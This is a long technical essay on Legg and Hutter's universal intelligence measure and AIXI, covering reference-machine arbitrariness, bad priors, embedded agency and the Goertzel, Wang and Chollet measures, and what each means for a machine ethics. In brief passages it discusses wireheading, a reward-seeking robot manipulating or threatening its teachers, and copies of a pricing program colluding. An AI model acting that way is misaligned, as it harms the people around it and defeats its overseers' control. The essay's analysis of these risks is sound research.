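$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

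The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI treats every program $q$ as a possible description of its environment. The last sum covers the programs that would produce a particular sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the agent's actions. Each program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. Programs that conflict with what has already happened drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns. The square brackets contain the total reward from the current turn to the last.

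The alternating sums and maximums represent planning. For each action it could take, AIXI averages over what the environment might send back, then assumes it will choose its best action on the next turn, and so on to the end of its lifetime. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that an opponent chooses the replies.

Suppose two turns remain and only two programs still fit AIXI's experience. Under the first, which is two bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time and the right lever gives nothing. Under the second, which is three bits long, these rewards are swapped. Under both, a middle lever gives 0.35. The shorter program has twice the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives it a probability of two-thirds.

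The left-hand lever gives an average reward of 0.33 on the next turn, slightly less than the middle one. But pulling it also reveals which program is correct. If it gives a reward, AIXI pulls it again and earns 1.0 in total. If it doesn't, AIXI switches to the right-hand lever and earns 0.5. The average is 0.83, compared with 0.70 for pulling the middle lever twice, so AIXI starts with the left-hand lever. With only one turn left, it would have chosen the middle one. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries things out whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later.

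Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an early short version of their work, rewrite the measure in a way that explains why AIXI comes top:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V(\pi, \xi), \qquad \text{where } \xi = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for a mixture of all the environments, which works like a lottery that places the agent in an environment at random, with simple environments more likely. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in this lottery. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the same lottery, given everything it has observed so far, so no other policy can score higher if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

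Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's perfect performance on it is not independent evidence that either the measure or AIXI captures intelligence. AIXI is also not the best agent in every environment. A chess program that already knows the rules will beat it at first, because AIXI begins with no knowledge of any particular world. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so its main use is as an upper limit.

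### How the measure ranks simple agents

Legg and Hutter test the formula by checking that it ranks some very simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks below all others except those that try to fail. It collects some reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, for the same reason as the specialist in the worked example.

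Both rank below an agent that keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. It chooses the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It is very bad at chess, but it can learn basic patterns in many environments.

In one test environment, this agent earns a reward only when it changes its action from the previous turn. It cannot learn to alternate because its table doesn't record what it did last. Legg and Hutter's next agent keeps statistics on the last two turns, so it can learn this pattern.

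The last of their simple agents also looks two turns ahead. A playground slide illustrates the advantage. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a reward sixteen times as large on the way down. Rewards in this environment halve every turn to keep the total within the limit. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, although it could earn about five times as much by climbing and sliding repeatedly.

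The ranking matches common sense, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally. They say the agent with a longer memory can adapt to any pattern that the simpler one can. However, it also has a larger table to fill, and learning slowly can forfeit much of the available reward. If rewards halve every turn, only about a thousandth of the total is left after ten turns. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

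### What the measure includes and leaves out

The formula has no term for learning or adaptation, but an agent needs both to score well because it must use a single policy in every environment, without knowing in advance which one it is in. In the coin game, always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an agent that notices this and switches to "two" will earn more. Both versions of the game belong to $E$, so the agent that adapts does better overall. Learning from fewer turns also raises the score, because the agent misses less reward. The amount of computation an agent uses does not affect its score.

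The measure does not include the ability to choose goals, since the reward comes from the environment. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter consider whether reward should instead be internal to the agent, as pain is to a person who touches something hot. They reject this because a perfect agent with complete control over its reward would always give itself the maximum, which would make the measure meaningless. They say the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that looks at the state of the environment and issues rewards, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity. Real machines may be able to interfere with such a system, a problem known as wireheading.

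A high score therefore shows that an agent will pursue almost any goal the reward represents, good or bad. Hutter asks what would happen if AIXI controlled a robot in human society, with teachers supplying part of the reward. One possibility he lists is that the robot would manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward.

A low score does not guarantee that an agent is incapable, either. A machine that pursued one fixed aim of its own and ignored the reward would do badly in nearly every environment, even if it was extremely good at achieving that aim. A specification that relied on a threshold for universal intelligence would miss this machine, which is another reason to ask designers separately where a machine's goals come from.

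### The measure in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report from Google DeepMind, shows how researchers use the measure now. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They describe three points on a scale of intelligence. AGI is a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) does better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. At the far end is universal AI, which they define as AIXI.

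The report says that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. It gives neither AGI nor ASI a numerical value of $\Upsilon$. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending well beyond humans, and argue that this makes precise thresholds unnecessary as long as ASI scores much higher than AGI.

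That is enough for discussing how AI might progress, but people deciding which machines a rule covers need a threshold. The report also assumes that systems which surpass people at human activities will score higher on universal intelligence too. This is plausible, but nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

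Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. They warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Another option is to keep every task and give the relevant ones more weight, but the report adopts neither approach. A specification of ethics seems to need some such adjustment, since the machine's conduct in environments that no person will ever encounter hardly matters.

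According to the report, AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure together. To compare AIXI with a trained model, AIXI would first need the same training data. A specification that mentions universal intelligence should therefore state whether the measure applies to the trained model or to the process that produced it.

Engineers have built working approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that recent progress in AI owes little to this line of work, but they see a resemblance between language models and AIXI. A language model learns to predict text from a vast range of sources, and AIXI combines a very general predictor with planning. They think this resemblance gives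 some support to the view that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

The theory is more directly useful for designing tests. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems are quickly reaching top scores on existing benchmarks, and that nobody knows how to build a finite, practical test of general intelligence above the human level. One possible approach they mention is SuperARC, a benchmark that generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity. Its tasks do not come from human examinations, so its designers can keep making them more complex after machines have overtaken people.

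## Checking the formula: arbitrary choices, computability and missing parts

Universal intelligence measures an environment's complexity by the length of a program on a reference machine, but the formula does not specify which machine. This choice is the first thing to check because it can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### The choice of reference machine

In the worked example, the generalist and the chess specialist faced three environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the last of which was chess. Suppose another reference machine has a built-in command for chess, much as many programming languages have one for sorting a list. On that machine, the complexities might be 4, 5 and 1 bits.

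| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist: reward × weight | Specialist: reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.038 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.019 | 0 |
| Third (chess) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.300 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.500 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.356** | **0.500** |

The generalist led by 0.244 to 0.031 on the first machine. On this one the specialist leads, although both agents behave exactly as before.

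The *invariance theorem* limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. A difference of 200 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, complexity is in the exponent, so the same difference can multiply an environment's weight by $2^{200}$.

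Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They reported that the ranking of the simple agents they compared was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. But Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any single environment, an unnatural choice of machine can make the score depend almost entirely on that environment.

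His proof describes how to build the machine. If the chosen environment is chess, the one-digit program "1" runs chess. A program that begins with eleven zeros runs whatever follows them on an ordinary machine, and a program with between one and ten leading zeros does nothing. The result is still a universal computer, since it can run any program with eleven zeros added to the front. But chess now has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight below a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore half its chess reward plus a negligible remainder, which would be even smaller with more zeros.

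Hibbard used a finite set of environments to show why giving all environments the same weight fails as a neutral alternative. Each environment is a small machine with a fixed list of states, and each action moves it to another state and produces an observation and a reward. He gave machines of the same size equal weight and included only those that never return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

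For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that gives 0 and is otherwise identical. No state recurs, so the agent cannot tell from its history which of the two it faces. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps to predict their future, which means that somebody has to choose the weights.

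### Bad priors

AIXI uses the same weights as its *prior*, the probabilities it gives to environments before observing anything. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) investigated how an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine affects AIXI.

One of their machines starts every program with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions. All possible strings count equally, so if the string is as long as AIXI's lifetime, every sequence of actions has the same expected reward and AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another.

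Another machine produces a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose AIXI can press a left button that gives an average reward of 0.2 or a right button that gives a reward of 1. The prior assigns a probability of about 91% to a world in which pressing the right button permanently ends all reward, and 9% to the usual mixture of environments. AIXI therefore estimates that the right button is worth at most 0.09 and presses the left one. The left button gives the same reward in both cases, so pressing it never provides evidence against the imaginary punishment. AIXI keeps pressing it as long as it expects a reward of more than about 0.1 from doing so.

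The same construction works for any policy that a program can compute, and it has awkward consequences for universal intelligence:

- An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent can on an ordinary machine.
- An ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a rigged machine, while the best agents there score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine gives it very nearly the top score.

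Leike and Hutter also examined *Pareto optimality*, a standard that does not depend on the reference machine. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy, because each has some environment that rewards its choices and punishes any others. They concluded that Hutter's theory is only a "relative theory of intelligence".

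### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious fix is to find a reference machine that everyone accepts as natural. Legg and Hutter mentioned Markus Müller's attempt to identify the simplest universal machines. Müller rated machines by how easily other machines could simulate them and looked for a stable set of ratings, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists.

Another proposal is to pick an ordinary machine and allow only machines with short translators to and from it. The choice of ordinary machine is still arbitrary, and the rule might not exclude dogmatic priors. The machine in the button example needs only four extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the opposite direction has to contain the favoured policy, but "always press left" is a very short program. A limit on translator length would therefore do more to exclude complicated dogmas than simple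 ones.

Designers could instead make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must try actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous, which would make it unsuitable for running a power station. It can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best possible performance may be very poor. BayesExp changes only the agent, so an examiner who wants to score it still has to choose a reference machine.

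Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops one very short program from dominating the score, and the maximum leaves a finite set of environments, so complex ones can count as much as simple ones, or more. This seems the most practical of the repairs, but the measure would no longer be universal. Hibbard chose numerical languages because people describe the physical world largely in numbers, so the score would measure intelligence in worlds somewhat like ours.

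### Estimating the score by sampling

Even after an examiner has chosen a reference machine, nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and $K$ is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the sum by generating random programs, letting an agent interact with the environment that each program described, and averaging the rewards. Short programs are generated more often, which replaces the explicit weights, so the examiner doesn't have to compute $K$. They called the result the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*.

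Legg and Veness used an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. Each program read the agent's actions and wrote a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Some programs never finish, and no general method can detect all of them, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in one turn. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

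They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In trials of 100,000 turns, the random agent scored lowest. Next came an agent that recorded the average reward for each action but ignored its observations, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI, scored highest. The length of the trials affected which agent rated as most intelligent. When Legg and Veness shortened the trials, MC-AIXI fell from first place because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order.

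The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape or the order in which programs wrote their output. But these were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that a single reference machine provided only one data point. Their evidence is also mainly that the results matched their expectations. This shows that a reasonable choice of machine can give reasonable results for simple programs, but not how the test would rank people or modern AI systems.

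Legg and Veness cite a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that gives some reason for doubt. People and programs were tested in small, randomly constructed environments, and the people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit humans. A rule covering every machine that matched humans on that test would include programs too limited to do much harm.

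The SuperARC benchmark still uses program complexity to design tests. Genewein and colleagues note that the limits of practical computability also apply to advanced AI. A bad prior can also affect a computable version of AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents *AIXItl*, a version with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

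### Whether Occam's razor justifies the weights

Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but reject this appeal. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers have arguments for simplicity, but these concern how much computation is needed and how well a prediction carries over to new data.

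The complaint about vagueness is only partly right, because Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly once someone has chosen a reference machine. Choosing the machine is still a problem. Dominitz and Manski also criticise the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to settle on one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That criticism doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every program that fits its experience.

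They add that simple and complex things exist side by side, as when particles form galaxies and cells form mammals. This is weak evidence against the weights, because the formula measures the length of the rules that govern a world, and short rules can produce intricate results.

Their main objection, that nothing shows simpler environments to be more probable, is harder to answer. Hibbard partly answers it by noting that if infinitely many environments have weights with a finite total, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases, so some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in the long run. But this doesn't require the weight to halve with every added bit of complexity, and it places no restriction on the first million environments. The no-free-lunch result doesn't justify the exact weights either, since it requires only that environments be predictable to some extent.

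Hibbard adds a reason why Occam's razor suits agents better than intelligence tests. An agent looks for programs as answers, and shorter answers are better, but a test uses programs as questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably should count for more.

Dominitz and Manski point out that averaging over environments is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty. The *maximin* criterion ranks options by their worst result. *Minimax regret* ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best result available in each environment. Neither criterion needs weights, so neither depends on a reference machine.

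In the chess example, the generalist's worst reward is 0.6 and the specialist's is 0, so maximin favours the generalist. If these are the only two options, the generalist's largest regret is 0.4, at chess, and the specialist's is 0.6, so minimising the largest regret also favours the generalist, however many bits it takes to describe chess.

These criteria are of little use for comparing agents over the set of all computable environments. One environment gives zero reward no matter what the agent does, so every agent's worst-case reward is 0. Minimax regret does little better, because for any agent whose first action is predictable, some environment gives the full reward for a different first action and nothing for the agent's own.

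An examiner therefore has to restrict the environments or weight them, and both require a judgement about which environments matter. Dominitz and Manski argue that intelligence is largely the ability to make that judgement by specifying a realistic set of possibilities, though they admit that "realistic" is vague too. Their objection undermines the claim that rationality alone determines the weights, but it does not refute the formula as a definition.

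### An agent outside its world

In the formula, the environment never affects the agent's program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. A real machine runs on hardware that can overheat, lose its memory or be unplugged. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent which does not recognise this may take serious risks. They also note that a machine built exactly to the formula would compute for ever and never act, because the formula ignores the time and resources that thinking takes.

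Orseau and Ring remove these assumptions in stages. They start by allowing the agent only a fixed amount of time and memory for each turn, with a default action if it takes too long. They then store its program and memory inside the environment. The agent can propose a new version of its own program, but the environment determines which version actually runs next. Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so the agent has only as much computing power as its world provides. The best agent is then the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

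$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent at time $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of its earlier states, and $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns those states into the next one. The utility function $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The formula no longer includes separate terms for actions and observations, because they are now events in the world.

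Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 after it is destroyed, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from elsewhere on the grid, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and avoid them to survive.

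The goal here is a state of the world, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula uses a reward signal, which is open to wireheading. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the interviewer recalls that Ring and Orseau had shown that some kinds of advanced agent maximise reward by taking control of their own inputs. Scoring the heart directly avoids making a signal the goal, but someone still has to write the utility function, and the one in the example gives the agent no reason to spare anything else on the grid.

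Greater realism creates new problems. The formula requires $\rho$, a description of the universe, and Orseau and Ring say that people have very little insight into it. The boundary between agent and world can also blur after the first step, so it becomes unclear what is being scored. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory is useful, because it assumes so little. In a working paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent that reasons about its future versions in a simple way can put off an important task for ever.

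In more recent work that stays closer to AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that treats its own actions as products of the same kind of program that generates its observations. They prove that it can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, which just copies the agent's last action. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. The variant does learn environments that involve no chance if its probabilities are rescaled in a standard way. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that enlarges the set of possible environments to include ones that contain agents like AIXI, though this approach still assumes unlimited computation.

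*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops that approach for worlds with several agents. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so what an agent learns about itself can be evidence about others. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to refuse. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for short programs favours worlds that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several of them.

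Embedding may also offer a way to choose the reference machine. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computer that runs the agent, and uses that computer as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour. If universal intelligence were defined this way, each world would determine its own reference machine. But agents in different worlds would then have no common scale, and universal intelligence is supposed to compare agents across worlds.

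### Consequences for an ethics built on the formula

If a rule applies to products above a certain level of universal intelligence, whoever chooses the reference machine largely decides which products the rule covers. A developer could look for a reference machine that gives its product a low score, to avoid the rule. Regulators should therefore choose the reference machine before they see the products, and check that the products rank the same way on several other reference machines. If they don't, the rule needs another basis, such as a list of what a product can do.

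Testing on a sample of environments can also miss rare dangers. If a machine behaves dangerously in an environment that comes up once in 100,000 draws, a test with 10,000 draws has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the test includes that environment, thousands of small successes can outweigh one disaster in the average score. Averages may be acceptable for measuring ability, but prohibitions on serious harm need a worst-case standard over a stated set of situations. Experts on the machine's intended use can choose those situations better than a random program generator can.

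The dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to any computable policy, including a decent one. But to make a machine behave well this way, the designers would have to write out the whole policy, which they could not do for a general machine in the first place. The agent would also abandon the policy once it expected too little reward from following it, and good conduct matters most when it means giving up reward.

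An ethics written for an agent outside its world will omit the agent's own hardware, off switch and copies, so these need explicit treatment. Cooperation between copies, for instance, is not always desirable, since two copies of a pricing program could use the same reasoning to keep prices high. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment computes the agent, the only genuine choices belong to those who wrote its initial program. On that view, a specification should impose duties on the programmers as well as on the machine.

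## Alternatives that measure learning, adaptation and efficiency

Universal intelligence includes every computable environment, leaves out how much computation an agent uses, and reflects learning only through the reward it produces. Researchers who disagreed with these choices have proposed other measures. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must perform tasks from the start or learn to perform them, and by which tasks count. The choice of definition affects which machines an ethics covers, because the same machine can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

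### Weighting the environments an agent will meet

In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel set out to find a definition that was neither too mathematically general nor too closely modelled on humans. A year later, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he introduced *pragmatic general intelligence*, which replaces the universal weights with weights for the environments and goals that matter in a particular case. His later survey, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), writes it as

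$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g, \mu)\, \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g, \mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. $V$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect while it pursues the goal over a period $T$. The term $\tau$ is 1 if that period is a sensible length of time over which to judge the goal, and 0 if it isn't. A grower would judge "keep the seedlings alive" over a month but not over a minute.

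In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal is part of the environment. Goertzel's agent receives its goal as a separate input, so the same environment can be paired with many goals, each weighted by how likely it is there. For example, "keep the seedlings alive" might have a large weight in a greenhouse and none in a chess game.

A second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides by the resources the agent uses:

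$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T,\, Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g, \mu)\, \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\, \eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into a single number, $Q$, and $\eta(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses that amount of resources. He also defines *intellectual breadth*, which is the entropy of the agent's success across contexts. Breadth is zero if all success comes from one context and rises as success spreads more evenly.

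The generalist and the chess specialist from the earlier worked example show how these measures differ. Suppose a chess club choosing between them expects to use the machine for chess 80% of the time and for each of the two other environments 10% of the time. Each environment has one goal. The generalist earns 0.6 everywhere and uses two units of resources, while the specialist earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere, and uses four units.

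| Measure | Generalist | Chess specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, on the first reference machine | 0.244 | 0.031 |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Intellectual breadth | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |

The specialist is the better purchase if computing is free, but the generalist is better if the club pays for each unit of computing. Breadth is a poor guide in either case, because a machine that earned 0.006 everywhere would be as broad as the generalist.

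Goertzel's weights avoid the problem of choosing a reference machine, and he describes a way to estimate both measures by observing a real system in its environment. But someone has to forecast where the machine will work and what people will ask of it. An environment with no weight contributes nothing to the score, however badly the machine would behave there. This is a problem because designers cannot list a general machine's situations in advance, which is largely why it needs an ethics. The goal weights are more useful to a specification writer because they could include the goals of people who intend harm. The score would then reflect how well the machine would serve both a fraudster and a grower.

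Dividing by resources can rank a simple device above a far more capable system. Suppose a timer that waters every other morning uses one unit of resources, earns 0.97 on the seedling tray, which has a weight of 0.01, and earns nothing anywhere else. Its efficient score is 0.0097. A large model that earns nearly full reward in every environment but uses 1,000 units scores about 0.001, roughly a tenth as much. If a rule applied to every system above a threshold on this scale, any threshold low enough to cover the model would also cover the timer.

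Legg and Hutter regard resource limits in a definition as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, they already restrict what a real machine achieves. If somebody did build a machine with unlimited computing power, it would be strange to call it unintelligent for that reason. Leaving limits out seems right for deciding whether a machine is capable enough to need rules, since a machine that uses a lot of computing power can do as much damage as one that uses little. Resource use still affects how many copies people can run, so a specification should record it separately. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* similarly suggests treating low resource use as one objective alongside the others, as an alternative to dividing by resource use.

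### Wang: working without enough knowledge or time

Goertzel's formula gives a lower score to an agent that uses a lot of resources. Wang instead defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, a system must be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks.

Openness allows limits on the form of a task but not on its content. A system that reads only English can qualify, but it must respond reasonably to any request in English, including one that is beyond its present skills or contradicts its beliefs.

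A machine that answers a clinic's telephone might have a queue of callers, including one whose symptoms match nothing in its records, and the ambulance service might need a decision within two minutes. If no stored procedure fits and there isn't time to consider every possibility, Wang's system would use whatever experience seemed relevant and give the best answer it had when time ran out.

Wang distinguishes this from the economist Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*, which holds that people make reasonable choices within the limits of their knowledge and attention. A system with limited resources can still have enough of them if it accepts only the tasks it can handle. The clinic's machine would satisfy Simon's description if it hung up on every unusual caller, but Wang's requirement of openness rules that out. He also distinguishes his view from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's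 *bounded optimality*, which asks for the most successful behaviour possible with the available information and computing power. Wang objects that a system under his conditions has to assemble a procedure for each problem while the time available keeps changing, so it can't simply select the best program from a given set.

Wang argues that a system can solve a problem even if its knowledge and resources were insufficient, because the shortage exists when the system begins the task. At that point, nobody knows whether the available knowledge and time will be enough, and the system cannot rely on a procedure that guarantees they will be.

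According to Wang, intelligence is an advantage when the environment changes, but slowly enough for past experience to remain useful. In an environment that hardly changes, a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient, and in complete chaos neither routine nor learning helps.

Wang does not turn his definition into a score, partly because he doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure intelligence. He argues that intelligence tests work for people because people start with similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. Computers have no such common starting point, and engineers can build a machine that does well on an intelligence test but cannot do or learn anything else.

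A single test result may also fail to represent the system being tested. In NARS, Wang's own program, the answer to a question depends on what the system has experienced and what else it is doing at the time, so asking again may produce a different answer by a different route. *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (Wang, 2010) recommends both comparing systems with human intelligence and analyzing theoretically what each design assumes and implies.

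Wang's caution is reasonable, but an examiner can measure adaptation without a fixed set of problems. The examiner could teach the clinic's machine a new procedure and record how many examples it needs, whether it remembers the procedure a month later, and whether learning it has damaged older skills. These are separate measurements, and combining them into one score would again require weights.

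The definition also bears more directly on ethics, because a machine that often has too little time and knowledge will regularly be unable to follow an instruction to do what is best. Its designers therefore have to specify what it should do when it runs out of time. The clinic's machine, for example, might send the ambulance.

### Chollet: skill in proportion to what went in

Chollet set out his measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. His measure therefore compares the skill a system reaches with what the system needed to reach it. Leaving out the weights for different tasks, skill levels and courses of training, the formula is

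$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience. Chollet defines all three with Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level of skill, and let $K(S \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of $x$.

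*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the training examples leave open:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}})}{K(S)}$$

where $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If a machine trains on trays that dry out every third day and the test uses the same trays, the difficulty is close to 0. It is higher if the test includes trays in full sun and trays with broken probes.

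*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid \text{system at the start})}{K(S)}$$

Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task doesn't count, so a gardening machine pays no penalty for knowing the rules of chess.

*Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives during training:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \left[ K(S \mid \text{system}_t) - K(S \mid \text{system}_t, \text{data}_t) \right]$$

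At each step $t$, this counts only what the new data adds to what the system already has. A repeated lesson adds nothing if the system has absorbed it, but counts again if it hasn't, which is why experience can be greater than 1.

Suppose two machines learn to run an unfamiliar greenhouse and end up equally good at it. The task's difficulty is 0.5, and both machines start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, and the slow one needs 2.3.

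- Quick learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0
- Slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

The machines would get equal scores on a test of final skill, while Chollet's formula gives one five times the score of the other. But the formula can also reward a machine that learns nothing. If engineers built the whole solution into a third machine, it would have priors of 1 and need no experience, so it would score 0.5, which is higher than the slow learner's score. Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem, because a machine with one built-in solution gets no credit for the tasks it can't do.

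The measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so it cannot be computed exactly, and its value changes with the reference machine. It is even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how much of the vast training text bears on a given task. The relevant text counts as experience if measurement begins before training, while whatever the model absorbed counts as priors if measurement begins at release. Both belong in the formula's denominator. The formula also measures how far a learner generalises without specifying which rule it should generalise to, whereas the weakest-rule account specifies this directly.

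A specification writer can learn different things from a machine's final skill and its learning efficiency. The two greenhouse machines can do equal harm in the greenhouse today, but the quick learner is more likely to acquire skills that nobody considered when writing the rules. Its specification will therefore need more frequent review.

### What the score on ARC-AGI-3 belongs to

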